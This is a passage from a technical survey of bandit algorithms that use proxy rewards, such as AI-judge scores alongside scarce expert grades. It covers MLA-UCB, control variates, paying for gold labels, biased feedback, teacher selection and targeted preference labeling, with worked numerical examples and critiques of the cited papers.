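A similar term appears even when the bound is correct if the learner keeps relying on biased feedback. Castiglioni, Lunghi and Marchesi (2026), in *Breaking the $T^{3/4}$ Barrier for Regret Minimization With Bi-Dimensional CDFs*, study a pricing problem in which each trial also gives estimates of the rewards of related arms, with errors of up to $\varepsilon$. Their algorithm averages this feedback and adds $\varepsilon$ to each upper bound. Its regret is at most of order

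$$\sqrt{\alpha T}+\varepsilon T,$$

ignoring logarithms, where $\alpha$ is the largest number of arms of which no two give information about each other. Sharing feedback replaces the number of arms with the smaller $\alpha$, but the uniform error adds up to $\varepsilon$ per round.

With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 10,000 rounds, the second term is 1,000, while $\sqrt{KT}$ for three arms is 173, so the guarantee is worse with sharing than without it. In the pricing problem, the learner can reduce $\varepsilon$ by exploring more before it starts sharing feedback. More scores from the same biased judge would not reduce $\varepsilon$. MIN-UCB avoids a linear loss by keeping a separate gold-only bound, but this also requires a valid $\zeta$.

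A wrong bound is hard to notice because the learner rarely grades the arms it has rejected. The laboratory can set aside some grades for those arms to check the bound. In the example, 200 grades of B would show with 95% confidence that B is worth at least 0.82, which is more than the 0.80 that the stated bound allows.

### Where a bound could come from

For some proxies, the gap can be bounded using past experience. For hyperparameter tuning, the search for good training settings, Wang and colleagues suggest using public benchmarks, which record how far a partly trained model's validation loss can be from its final value. This distance usually shrinks as training continues. Cheung and Lyu cite work that constructs bounds by cross-validation, which tests a model on data not used to fit it. None of these methods was designed for an AI judge, whose errors don't shrink predictably with the number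 of scores.

Measuring the judge's gap separately for each template would use up much of the gold-standard feedback the laboratory hoped to save. With that many paired items, the laboratory could correct the judge's average directly and would not need a bound.

A bound saves more gold-standard feedback if it carries over from old templates to new ones. Suppose the laboratory has measured the gap accurately for 20 past templates, and the largest is 0.08. If a new template is like a random draw from the same source, the chance that its gap is larger than all 20 is 1 in 21, or about 5%. With a bound of 0.08, the laboratory should therefore expect about five of 100 new templates to break it. The theorems require the bound to hold for every template, although for MF-UCB the harmful case is when the judge underrates the best template by more than the bound.

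New templates may also differ systematically from old ones. If the laboratory keeps the templates that score highest with the judge, it will tend to select those that the judge overrates, and their gaps may be larger than any the laboratory has measured. An AI judge's $\zeta$ is therefore usually an informed guess, and the regret guarantee is only as reliable as that guess. Algorithms that receive a judge score with every gold reward can avoid the problem, because they use the correlation between the two and don't need to know $\zeta$.

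## Bandit algorithms when each gold reward comes with its proxy

*Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proves a regret guarantee that holds however large the proxy's bias is and improves as the proxy's correlation with the gold reward increases.

In their model, each play of an arm reveals a gold reward and a machine-predicted reward for the same item. The learner also starts with a pool of predictions for each arm, without gold rewards. In the laboratory's case, the judge scores a pool of plans from each template in advance. In each round, the laboratory then picks a template, generates a plan, and gets both an expert grade and a judge score for it. The main analysis assumes that grades and scores are jointly normal, with averages, variances and correlations that the learner doesn't know. It also assumes that the plans in the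 pool come from the same distribution as the plans graded later.

The predictions can help even if they rank the arms in the wrong order or don't rank them at all. Suppose the judge sees only the research goal and scores how easy it is. Its average score over all goals is the same for every template, so it can't show which template is better. But if template A happened to get easy goals, its grades are probably too high, and the laboratory can adjust them downward.

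This is also why the algorithm needs no bound on the gap. It uses the pool only to check whether the graded plans were typical of their template, never to infer a high average grade from a high average score. A constant bias cancels out of that comparison.

### MLA-UCB step by step

The algorithm, Machine Learning-Assisted UCB (MLA-UCB), first plays each arm four times. Then, like other UCB algorithms, it plays the arm with the highest upper confidence bound in each round.

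The first step is to compute the corrected average from prediction-powered inference, $\hat\mu = \bar G_n - \hat\lambda\,(\bar S_n - \bar S_N)$, where $\hat\lambda$ is an estimate of the best weight from the arm's $n$ paired items and $N$ is the number of further scores in the arm's pool.

Ji and colleagues show that this average, $\hat\mu$, is the intercept from a linear regression of the $n$ grades on $S-\bar S_{\text{all}}$, where $\bar S_{\text{all}}$ is the average of all $n+N$ scores. So $\hat\mu$ is the predicted grade of a plan with an average score.

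A bandit algorithm needs bounds that hold after a handful of plays, but the usual intervals for prediction-powered inference can be too narrow with so few labels. The regression view helps because, when the data are normal, the errors in a fitted line have a known exact distribution even for small samples.

The error in $\hat\mu$ is the sum of two independent parts. One arises because $\bar S_{\text{all}}$ differs a little from the true average score, so the learner reads the line at slightly the wrong place. Its variance is $\rho^2\sigma^2/(n+N)$. The other arises because the learner fits the line to only $n$ grades, which scatter around it. Its variance is $Z(1-\rho^2)\sigma^2/n$, with

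$$Z = 1+\frac{n(\bar S_n-\bar S_{\text{all}})^2}{\sum_{i=1}^n (S_i-\bar S_n)^2}.$$

$Z$ grows when the graded plans have unusually high or low scores, because the learner then evaluates the line far from the middle of its data. With a large pool, $Z$ averages about 2 after four plays and 1.01 after 100.

The learner doesn't know $\sigma$ or $\rho$, so it has to estimate both variances. For the error in the line, it uses the variance $\hat\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ of the grades around the line. For the error in the average score, Ji and colleagues found no suitable estimate of $\rho^2\sigma^2$, so they use the full variance of the grades, $\hat\sigma^2$. This is too large, but it matters little if the pool is big. The upper confidence bound is

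$$\hat\mu + q_{n-2}(\delta)\left(\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{n+N}}+\sqrt{\frac{Z\,\hat\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{n}}\right).$$

Here $q_{n-2}(\delta)$ is the value that a Student's t variable with $n-2$ degrees of freedom exceeds with probability $\delta$. The t-distribution allows for the uncertainty in the estimated variances. Each part of the error exceeds its share of the bonus with probability at most $\delta$, so the arm's true average lies above the bound with probability at most $2\delta$. In round $t$, the algorithm sets $\delta = 1/(2t\sqrt{\ln t})$.

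In the earlier example with 100 grades, 10,000 further scores and a correlation of 0.8, the corrected average was 5.02. In round 1,000, $\delta$ is about 0.00019 and $q_{98}(\delta)$ is about 3.68. The bonus is therefore $3.68\times(0.010+0.060)$, or 0.26, and the upper bound is 5.28.

Without the judge, the standard algorithm for normal rewards of unknown variance (Cowan, Honda and Katehakis) would add a bonus of 0.39 to the plain average of the grades, 5.10. A smaller bonus lets the learner stop playing an inferior template sooner.

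### The regret guarantee

Suppose the pool for every inferior arm grows at least in proportion to $(\ln T)^{4/3}$. Ji and colleagues then prove that the expected regret of MLA-UCB is at most

$$\sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0}\frac{2\Delta_a\ln T}{\ln\!\left(1+\dfrac{\Delta_a^2}{\sigma_a^2(1-\rho_a^2)}\right)}+O\big((\ln T)^{5/6}\big).$$

For small shortfalls, each term of the sum is close to $2(1-\rho_a^2)\sigma_a^2\ln T/\Delta_a$, so the correlation reduces regret and variance by the same factor. The sum includes only the correlations of inferior arms, because only plays of those arms cause regret.

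For one inferior arm with a shortfall of 0.2, $\sigma = 1$ and $T = 100{,}000$, the leading term is:

| Correlation ρ | Leading term of regret | Plays of the inferior arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 117 | 587 |
| 0.5 | 89 | 443 |
| 0.8 | 44 | 219 |
| 0.95 | 13 | 67 |

If an algorithm's regret grows more slowly than every power of $T$ on every problem of this kind, it cannot improve on this leading term. The proof compares the true world with one in which an inferior arm is slightly better than the best arm but its scores have the same distribution. The pool looks the same in both worlds, so the learner cannot use it to tell them apart, however large it is. The learner has to rely on the part of the grades that the scores don't predict.

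Each paired observation of the arm adds about

$$\frac12\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\Delta_a^2}{\sigma_a^2(1-\rho_a^2)}\right)$$

to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two worlds, and the learner needs a total of about $\ln T$. Dividing one by the other gives the number of plays in the table. The logarithm appears because the learner doesn't know the variance. In the second world the grades are also more spread out, which makes the higher average harder to notice. This costs little here: with a known variance, the 117 would be 115.

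These results describe how regret grows in the long run, and they promise much less at 100,000 rounds. The quantity $(\ln T)^{4/3}$ is only 26 at that point, but it leaves out a large constant. In the more detailed theorem, the learner picks a number $\nu$ below 1 and needs a pool of

$$N_a \ge \frac1\nu\left(\frac{2\ln T}{\ln\!\big(1+\Delta_a^2/(24\sigma_a^2)\big)}+3\right).$$

The leading term then has $(\sqrt{1-\rho_a^2}+\sqrt\nu)^2$ instead of $1-\rho_a^2$. For the arm in the table, the pool must contain $13{,}830/\nu$ scores. At $\rho=0.8$, the guarantee is better than 117 only if $\nu$ is below 0.16, which requires more than 86,000 scores. With 1.4 million scores, the leading term is still 59.

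The remainder is also large. One part of it, given in full in the proof, is about 138 for this arm, three times the leading term of 44. For useless predictions, Ji and colleagues state the second-order term of the bound as $(\ln T)^{5/6}$ for MLA-UCB and $(\ln T)^{3/4}\ln\ln T$ for the standard algorithm. The first grows faster, yet they write that MLA-UCB has the better bound in this term.

Simulations suggest that the algorithm does much better than the proof guarantees. In one set, with five arms and 1,000 rounds, the best arm had the lowest average prediction. About 1,000 predictions per arm were enough for nearly all of the benefit. With at least 500 predictions per arm, MLA-UCB had lower regret than the standard algorithm whenever $\rho^2$ was above 0.1, and its regret fell roughly in proportion to $\rho^2$.

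### Control variates with a known average

Earlier work assumed that the learner knows each arm's average proxy value exactly. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Control Variates* (Verma and Hanawal, 2021) gives the example of a platform that assigns jobs to servers and wants to learn which server is fastest. Large jobs take longer, and the platform knows the average job size from past data. If a server gets unusually large jobs, the platform can correct that server's average service time to account for them. The paper's algorithm, UCB-CV, is essentially MLA-UCB with an unlimited pool.

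The regret bound for UCB-CV also shrinks with $1-\rho^2$, but in most cases it is too loose to show that control variates help. It contains a t-distribution quantile that has no closed form, so Verma and Hanawal say they can't compare it directly with other bounds. They report that the square of the quantile is at most $3.726\ln T$, and another factor in the bound tends to 1. These values allow a rough comparison. For the arm in the table, the leading term is about 309 at $\rho=0.8$, compared with 117 for the standard algorithm without any proxy. The bound for UCB-CV drops below 117 only when the correlation exceeds about 0.93.

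Much of the difference arises because UCB-CV uses a failure probability of $1/t^2$, far smaller than MLA-UCB's. In Verma and Hanawal's simulations with ten arms, UCB-CV did have lower regret than UCB1 and several other algorithms that ignore control variates.

Knowing the average exactly is a strong requirement. If the assumed average is wrong, the correction biases the arm's estimate, and further plays don't remove the bias. When Verma and Hanawal added errors to the assumed averages, regret rose with the size of the error. With large errors, UCB-CV did worse than algorithms without control variates.

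MLA-UCB's bonus accounts for the uncertainty of a finite pool, but a pool from the wrong distribution would cause the same kind of harm. Ji and colleagues argue that their method needs only a modest pool, so the learner can use only recent data, since older data may no longer be representative. This argument rests more on their simulations, where 1,000 predictions were enough, than on their theorem, which uses much larger pool sizes.

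Verma, Hanawal and Rajkumar (2026), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Limited Control Variates*, consider a learner that sees a gold reward in every round but the proxy in only some of them. Their algorithm computes a corrected average from the rounds with a proxy and a plain average from the rest, then weights each by its precision. With $n$ paired and $k$ unpaired rewards, the best combination has variance

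$$\frac{(1-\rho^2)\sigma^2}{n+k(1-\rho^2)}.$$

With 50 rewards that have a proxy, 50 that don't, and a correlation of 0.8, the effective sample size is 189, compared with 278 if all 100 had a proxy. In simulations by Verma and colleagues, regret fell as the proxy became available more often. However, they have no finite-time regret guarantee, because the learner must estimate the weights from the same data and they know of no exactly unbiased variance estimate for the resulting estimate. Their setting is also the reverse of the laboratory's, where judge scores are plentiful and grades are scarce.

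### Batches of rewards that are not normal

Pass/fail grades and watch times aren't normally distributed, so the t-distribution bound isn't exact for them. Ji and colleagues therefore analyze a second version in which each play applies an arm to a batch of $m$ items and reveals $m$ pairs, because averages over a large batch are close to normal. The algorithm computes the same corrected average but replaces the t-quantile with $\sqrt{2\ln t}$ and multiplies the bonus by $1+m^{-1/3}$.

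The proof has to control very unlikely errors, where the normal approximation is usually worst. It does so with a result on averages divided by their own estimated spread, which stay close to normal further into the tails. The rewards, predictions and residuals must have thin tails (they must be *sub-Gaussian*), but the learner doesn't need to know how thin. For a large enough pool, the leading term of the regret per item in the batch is

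$$\sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0}\frac{2(1-\rho_a^2)\sigma_a^2\ln T}{m\Delta_a},$$

so the saving of $1-\rho_a^2$ carries over.

The theorem assumes very large batches, with $m$ at least $8(\ln T)^4$, which is about 18,000 items for 1,000 rounds. It also assumes that shortfalls are no larger than roughly $\sigma/\sqrt m$, about 0.007 for $\sigma=1$ with batches of that size, because otherwise the first batch from each arm would usually be enough to identify the best one. The paper's simulations used batches of 100 with 1,000 rounds, well outside these conditions, but the algorithm still reduced regret, most of all when $m\Delta^2$ was close to 1.

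Ji and colleagues also tried individual rewards that weren't normally distributed. Each was a sine function of two features plus noise, and they compared four kinds of prediction model. Without noise, linear regression had an average $\rho^2$ of 0.002 across the arms and a decision tree had 0.849. More accurate predictions led to lower regret. Even with the nearly useless linear predictions, regret was about the same as the standard algorithm's.

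### Choosing language models and videos

One of the paper's two applications is choosing among commercial language models. The arms were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The gold reward was the share of correct answers on a random batch of questions from MMLU-Pro, which has over 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. The proxy was whether Llama 3.1 70B, which anyone can run without paying for an API, answered the same questions correctly. This proxy was the same for all three arms, so it measured only how hard a batch was, like the judge that scores the ease of a research goal.

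The average $\rho^2$ was 0.146. Over 1,000 repetitions, Ji and colleagues found that regret fell in proportion to this value, which would be a drop of about 15%. At that correlation, 100 gold rewards with their proxies are about as informative as 117 without them.

The other application is video recommendation, with data from the app Kuaishou. The KuaiRec dataset records how nearly all of 1,411 users responded to each of 3,327 videos, so a simulation can look up the real outcome of any choice. The arms were 20 videos, and the reward was the time a user watched divided by the length of the video. A regression-tree model trained on the other videos made the predictions, and a held-out group of users supplied the pool. The average $\rho^2$ was only 0.073, and regret again fell roughly in proportion to it, which implies a reduction of about 7%.

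These gains are small. A judge whose correlation with expert grades is 0.8 within each template would reduce the leading term of regret by more than 60%, but such judges may be rare for strong models. When grades are pass/fail and the judge's verdicts are no more accurate than the model's answers, Dorner and colleagues' limit gives $\rho^2\le\frac12$, so the leading term can fall by at most half in the batched version.

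MLA-UCB also looks for the single video that is best on average, whereas a platform would rather choose a video for each user. Ji and colleagues leave this problem, the *contextual bandit*, to future work. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) proves a bound for contextual bandits with surrogate rewards. The bound includes a term of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{\alpha KT}$, ignoring logarithms, where $\varepsilon$ limits the error in the surrogate rewards and $\alpha$ is smaller when the arms give more information about one another. The guarantee therefore again depends on an error limit, which MLA-UCB avoids by using paired feedback.

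### The cost of gold feedback at every play

MLA-UCB reduces how often the learner plays inferior arms, but it still observes a gold reward in every round. In the example with 100,000 rounds, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.8 cuts the plays of the inferior template from about 587 to 219, but the experts still grade all 100,000 plans. Regret doesn't include this grading, since it counts only the quality lost by playing the inferior template.

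The method suits problems in which gold rewards arrive anyway. For example, a video platform records watch time for every video it shows, and its main loss comes from showing people videos they don't enjoy. The laboratory could collect fewer grades by stopping once it was confident of the best template, but MLA-UCB has no rule for when to stop.

MLA-UCB also can't reject a template on judge scores alone. It has to keep collecting expert grades for plans from that template until the corrected grades show that the template is worse. MF-UCB can eliminate a clearly bad template without any expert grades if it has a valid bound on the gap. With 100 inferior templates like the one in the example, MLA-UCB would need about 21,900 expert grades at a correlation of 0.8.

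A learner could save more of the experts' time by looking at the judge's score before deciding whether to request a grade. If the score already predicts the grade well, or if the grade is unlikely to change which template the learner prefers, the experts' time is better spent on another plan. *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward* (Lee, 2026) studies a learner that can make this choice in every round, with a fixed budget of gold labels.

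## Deciding when to pay for gold feedback

Instead of fixing a budget, as Lee does, one can charge the learner for each gold label. *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that plays an arm in every round and earns its reward, but sees the reward only if it pays a known cost $c$. Krueger and colleagues' agents paid the same kind of cost. One example is moderating short-lived messages, where software has to decide at once and only a paid reviewer can tell whether it decided correctly.

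The cost $c$ is in units of reward. If plans are worth between 0 and 1 and $c = 1$, an expert grade costs as much as the difference between a worthless plan and a perfect one.

### How many labels to buy

Many bandit algorithms have a worst-case regret of at most $C\sqrt n$ after $n$ rounds, where $C$ depends on the number of arms. That is an average of $C/\sqrt n$ per round. Suppose the learner pays for the first $n$ rewards, then stops paying and does no worse per round than before. Its total loss over $T$ rounds, including the price of the labels, is at most

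$$cn + \frac{CT}{\sqrt n}.$$

Buying more labels increases the first term and reduces the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$n = \left(\frac{CT}{2c}\right)^{2/3}, \qquad \text{total loss} \approx 1.89\,c^{1/3}(CT)^{2/3}.$$

With $C = 1$, $c = 1$ and 10,000 rounds, the learner buys about 292 labels and loses about 585 through wrong choices, for a total loss of about 877 including the price of the labels. If rewards were free, it would see all 10,000 of them and lose at most $C\sqrt T$, or 100. This gap grows with the number of rounds. With eight times as many rounds, the loss is four times as large when labels must be bought, but only 2.8 times as large when rewards are free. The price itself matters less. If labels cost eight times as much, the learner buys a quarter as many and its loss doubles.

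The constant $C$ greatly affects how many labels the learner buys. For UCB with two arms and a 5% failure probability, the formula that Tucker and colleagues use gives a $C$ of about 41, so the learner would buy about 3,450 labels instead of 292.

This learner has no proxy, so it learns nothing in rounds when it doesn't pay. If judge scores that correlate at 0.8 with the gold grades reduce the variance of the estimates to 0.36 of its original value, $C$ falls to 0.6 of its original value, and the number of grades bought and the total loss both fall by roughly 29%. Each grade is then worth 2.8 grades without the judge, but the learner uses part of that gain to make better choices instead of buying fewer grades.

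No algorithm can improve on the $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ rate in the worst case. The proof gives one arm an average reward of $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ and all the others $1/2$. A learner with far fewer than $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels can't reliably find the better arm, so it loses $\varepsilon/2$ in most rounds. Tucker and colleagues choose $\varepsilon = (c/T)^{1/3}$. Buying $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels then costs $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, and doing without them costs about half as much, so the learner suffers a loss of this order either way. With $c = 1$ and 10,000 rounds, $\varepsilon$ is 0.046, and the choice is between buying about 464 labels and losing about 232. (The constant in the proof is positive only with more than six arms, but a two-point argument gives the same rate for two.)

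### Rules for when to stop buying

In an ordinary bandit problem, if a learner with a fixed rule declines to buy a label once, it will never buy another, because it has learned nothing that could change its decision. It therefore only needs to decide when to stop buying.

The simplest algorithm, Fixed-N, requests the number of labels given by the formula and then continues without requesting more. With UCB1, the learner has to freeze the bonuses when the labels stop. Each bonus contains $\ln t$, so it would otherwise keep growing, and it would grow fastest for the arm with the fewest labels, which is usually an inferior one.

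Fixed-N buys the same number of labels however different the arms are. The Worth-it-Width algorithm adapts to the problem by comparing two costs. Telling apart two arms whose averages differ by $\Delta$ takes up to $8L/\Delta^2$ labels, where $L$ is a logarithmic factor, and choosing the wrong one for the whole period costs $T\Delta$. The two costs are equal at

$$\Delta = \left(\frac{8cL}{T}\right)^{1/3}.$$

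The algorithm stops when it has identified the better arm, or when no arm could plausibly beat the one it would choose by more than this width. For two arms, $c = 1$, 10,000 rounds and a 5% failure probability, the width is 0.22. With a million rounds it is 0.05, because a small difference between the arms adds up to more over a longer run.

A third rule, the Delta Max Regret heuristic, also works when the situation changes from round to round. Let $\Phi$ be an upper bound on the regret per round. The learner buys a label in round $t$ if

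$$(T-t)\,\big(\Phi_{\text{now}} - \Phi_{\text{with the label}}\big) \ge c.$$

In a linear model, the learner can calculate how much a label would reduce its uncertainty before seeing the label, because the reduction depends only on the action's features. It can therefore skip the label for a familiar case and request one for an unusual case later, although this rule has no regret guarantee.

Tucker and colleagues tested the methods on pairs of arms with yes-or-no rewards. The heuristic did at least as well as Worth-it-Width, especially when the arms were similar. An earlier method by Krueger and colleagues did better over short periods with similar arms, because it stopped sooner, but it chose the wrong arm more often. On data from Yahoo's front page, where the learner recommends one of 20 articles, the heuristic did about as well as a linear model given all the data for free.

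### When measuring bias means trying bad actions

A learner can also give up reward to gain information. Gaucher, Carpentier and Giraud (2022), in *The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback*, study evaluations biased against a group, such as when an examiner gives a minority group lower grades. An action's true, or gold, reward is a linear function of its known features. Every evaluation the learner sees is this reward plus noise, with an unknown amount $\omega$ added for one group and subtracted for the other.

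Suppose the judge adds $\omega = 0.08$ to every padded plan and subtracts it from every concise one:

| Template | Style | True value | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | padded | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| B | concise | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| C | concise | 0.30 | 0.22 |

The judge scores A above B, although B is better. As before, the laboratory can't discover this by collecting more scores for A and B. Suppose, though, that it knows from the templates' features that C is worth exactly half as much as A. The bias cancels when the scores of A and C are added, so their sum is 1.5 times A's value, and A must be worth $(0.68+0.22)/1.5 = 0.60$. This gives $\omega = 0.08$ and shows that B is better. However, every plan from template C loses 0.34.

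B is better only if $\omega$ is above 0.06, so the laboratory needs to estimate $\omega$ with a standard error of about 0.01. With noise of standard deviation 1, as in the paper, the test that loses the least uses about 7,600 plans from A and 5,200 from C, and loses about 2,070 in total. Using A forever would lose 0.04 per round, so the test makes up for its loss only over more than 50,000 rounds. An ordinary UCB algorithm would stop trying C early, because C is clearly not the best template, and would never detect the bias.

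The trade-off has the same form as before, with $\kappa$ in place of the price of a label. Here $\kappa$ is the smallest loss needed to estimate the bias with a variance of 1. Reducing the variance to $1/n$ adds a loss of $\kappa n$, and the remaining error adds about $1/\sqrt n$ per round. Balancing $\kappa n$ against $T/\sqrt n$ gives a regret of order $\kappa^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. Gaucher and colleagues prove an upper bound of this form with an extra factor of $(\ln T)^{1/3}$ and, for some sets of actions, a lower bound that matches it except for that factor. Their constant, $\kappa_*$, is the number of evaluations needed to estimate the bias with a variance of 1. It is small when the groups' features overlap and large when they are far apart, because distance makes it harder to separate the effect of the group from that of the features.

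The Fair Phased Elimination algorithm works in phases and doubles its precision in each. Within a group, it compares scores directly, since every action there has the same bias. To compare the groups, it estimates the bias using whichever actions give the required precision at the lowest estimated loss, even if those actions are poor. It drops a group once the other group's best action is clearly better. If greater precision would add more loss than it could prevent, the algorithm stops and plays the action that looks best.

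Regret grows only logarithmically if the actions stay fixed and one of them is clearly best. If one group contains all the near-best actions, the problem is about as hard as an ordinary linear bandit. The bounds don't depend on the size of the bias, since the learner needs the same precision whether $\omega$ is 0.08 or 0.8. However, the method assumes that the bias is constant within each group and that group membership is known. If the judge added more to some padded plans than to others, the laboratory couldn't use C to correct A's score.

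### Choosing whom to ask

A laboratory may also have several sources of feedback at different prices, such as students and professors. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026) call their version of this problem the Hidden Utility Bandit. At each step, the learner either plays an arm, which produces an item whose value the learner receives but can't see, or pays a teacher to compare two randomly chosen items. The teachers all have the same values, but they differ in price and in a rationality parameter $\beta$. Their answers follow the formula used to fit reward models, with the difference in value multiplied by $\beta$, so a teacher with a higher $\beta$ makes fewer mistakes.

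A noisier teacher can be more informative. Suppose the learner knows that one type of paper is worth 2 and needs to find out whether another is worth 6 or 8. A teacher with $\beta = 50$ prefers the second type almost every time in either case, so the learner finds out only which type is worth more. A teacher with $\beta = 0.25$ prefers it 73% of the time if it is worth 6 and 82% if it is worth 8, so the learner can estimate the difference in value from repeated answers. The learner may need this estimate to decide between a conference with a few very relevant papers and one with many moderately relevant papers.

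Too much noise removes this advantage. At $\beta = 0.01$ the two percentages are 51.0% and 51.5%, and telling them apart would take about 40,000 answers.

Active Teacher Selection, the paper's algorithm, maintains a probability distribution over the items' values and over what each arm produces. Before each step, it simulates many sequences of future plays and questions, then takes the action with the highest expected discounted value. It therefore asks a question when the answer is likely to improve later choices by more than the fee. With enough simulation, its choices converge to the best ones under its current distribution, but it has no regret bound for a limited number of steps.

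In the main experiment, a recommender chose among three conferences and could ask any of three professors, whose $\beta$ values were 0, 0.01 and 50. Freedman and colleagues ran 20 such problems 25 times each, for 1,000 steps per run. Active Teacher Selection earned more discounted reward and estimated the papers' values more accurately than methods that explored for 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stopped learning. When Active Teacher Selection could choose when to ask but not which professor answered, and the professor was picked at random, it usually failed to identify the best conference.

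The comparison with fixed schedules is less convincing than it looks, because those schedules relied on the middle professor. At $\beta = 0.01$, this professor would prefer the better of two papers only 52% of the time when their values differ by 8 points. A fixed schedule using the most accurate professor would be a fairer test of whether choosing when to ask helps.

In a second experiment, the arms were simulated COVID-19 vaccines and the teachers were tests: a symptom survey at \$1.20, an antigen test at \$42 and an RT-PCR test at \$62. Active Teacher Selection found the best vaccine with few tests, while the fixed schedules used many. But a method that gave vaccines at random and never tested earned slightly more reward on average, so by the stated objective the tests weren't worth their price over that period. The tests did show which vaccine to use afterward, but the objective didn't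 count that benefit.

### Weighing information against reward

Simulating future decisions takes a lot of computation, so Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, look for a rule that considers only the next step. In their problem, each arm produces one of two outcomes with unknown probability, and a person's preference between each arm's two outcomes is also unknown. The learner sees the outcome but not the reward, and can ask about the person's preference at a cost of 1.

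Common bandit algorithms fail here. Thompson sampling plays each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the data. Asking a question always has a reward of −1, so it is never the best action and the algorithm never selects it. The algorithm keeps choosing arms at random, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$. UCB has the same problem because it only takes actions that might be optimal.

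*Information-directed sampling* compares what an action costs with what it teaches. In each round, it chooses the probabilities of the possible actions to minimize

$$\frac{(\text{expected regret})^2}{\text{expected information gained}}.$$

Suppose playing the apparent best arm has an expected regret of 0.1 and gives 0.001 units of information, while asking the person has an expected regret of 1.8 and gives 0.2. The ratio of squared expected regret to information is 10 for always playing and 16.2 for always asking. Asking with a probability of about 5% lowers it to 3.1, so the algorithm mostly plays and occasionally asks. As it learns the person's preferences, further answers provide less information, so it asks less often.

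Jeon and Van Roy prove that the regret is at most of order $(KT)^{3/4}$, ignoring logarithms, where $K$ counts both arms and questions. In an experiment with 16 arms, averaged over ten random problems, the regret grew more slowly, at about $\sqrt T$. They compared this with learners that tried each action 100 or 500 times (3,200 or 16,000 steps in total) and then used the arm that looked best. These learners sometimes chose the wrong arm, and from then on their regret grew in proportion to $T$.

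The $\sqrt T$ rate is consistent with the $T^{2/3}$ lower bound because the bound is for the worst problem, while the experiment averages over random problems. In the worst problem, the arms differ by an amount just too small to be worth detecting, but few random problems have two nearly equal best arms. With $n$ labels, the learner is likely to make a mistake only if the best two arms are within about $1/\sqrt n$ of each other. This happens with probability about $1/\sqrt n$, and the mistake loses about $1/\sqrt n$ per round. The expected loss is then roughly $cn + T/n$, which is smallest at $n = \sqrt{T/c}$, where it grows as $\sqrt{cT}$.

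This calculation also suggests that exploring first and exploiting later isn't always a bad plan. Those learners' regret grew linearly because they explored for a fixed number of steps, however long the problem lasted. Fixed-N also stops learning early, but it requests more labels when $T$ is larger.

### Which comparisons to send to people

A laboratory collecting preference data often already has all its pairs of answers and has to decide whether a person or an AI should label each one. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al., 2025) sends selected comparisons to people and uses AI labels for the rest. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao et al., 2026) takes the same approach to predicting the preferences of people with different profiles, and selects the comparisons where the AI label's expected error is largest.

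Let $p$ be the probability that the AI labeler assigns to a person preferring the first answer, and $\bar q$ the average probability from three other, stronger models. The expected squared error of the AI label is then

$$\bar q(1-p)^2 + (1-\bar q)p^2 = (p-\bar q)^2 + \bar q(1-\bar q).$$

The labeler's expected error is high when it disagrees with the other models, or when those models are unsure. Suppose the labeler gives one comparison a probability of 0.95, but the other models average 0.20. The expected error is 0.72, compared with 0.25 for a comparison that all the models put at 0.50. Ding and colleagues' rule sends the first comparison to a person, whereas a rule based on the labeler's own uncertainty would send the second.

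They tested this on synthetic preferences, with gold labels for 20% of the comparisons. The table shows their results averaged over four collections of user profiles. Label quality is 100 × (1 − mean squared error).

| How the 20% was chosen | Label quality | Share of error removed | Quality for worst-predicted 10% of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gold labels | 81.6 | 0% | 77.5 |
| At random | 85.3 | 20% | 82.0 |
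| Labeler most uncertain | 86.5 | 27% | 82.2 |
| Other models disagree with one another | 87.1 | 30% | 83.6 |
| Highest expected error | 90.1 | 46% | 87.4 |
| Best possible choice, knowing all gold labels | 96.6 | 82% | 94.3 |

Selecting by uncertainty was slightly better than selecting at random, but made almost no difference for the people whose preferences were hardest to predict. Selecting by expected error removed more than twice as much error as random selection.

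The advantage also held in training. In a version that gave extra weight to a chosen group and to people whose preferences the labels represented poorly, the method recovered 75–86% of the improvement in predictions that a policy gets from gold labels for every comparison, while selecting by uncertainty recovered 40–49%. Part of the benefit comes from having three stronger models available. A laboratory with such models could also use them to label the remaining comparisons, which might make careful selection less useful.

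*Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) chooses which prompts to relabel by comparing the reward model with the policy. The method samples several answers to each prompt, then standardizes the reward model's scores and the policy's log-probabilities to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 within each prompt. An answer's conflict score is the absolute difference between its two standardized values. If its reward is 1.5 standard deviations above average and its log-probability is 1 below, the score is 2.5. The method selects prompts whose average conflict score is above a threshold and for which ranking the answers by reward correlates poorly with ranking them by log-probability. It gets new labels for the answers to those prompts, retrains the reward model on them, and then trains the policy.

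With the highest threshold in each task and labels from a stronger reward model, the trained policies received these average gold scores:

| Labels added | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Safety (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.32 | 3.92 |
| Random answers, same number | 1.03 | −0.64 |
| High-conflict answers | 3.36 | −2.90 |

Targeted labels were better than random ones in both tasks, including when GPT-4o supplied the labels. No person labeled anything, though, and a reward model supplied the gold scores as well. Raising the threshold improved the results even though it left fewer answers to label. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence for targeting, but random selection also improved, from 0.22 to 1.03 in the helpfulness task, as its number of labels fell, so something other than the choice of answers must have contributed.

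The rule also misses errors that the policy and the reward model share, such as a preference for padding. It is most useful when the policy is good enough to be right where the reward model is wrong.

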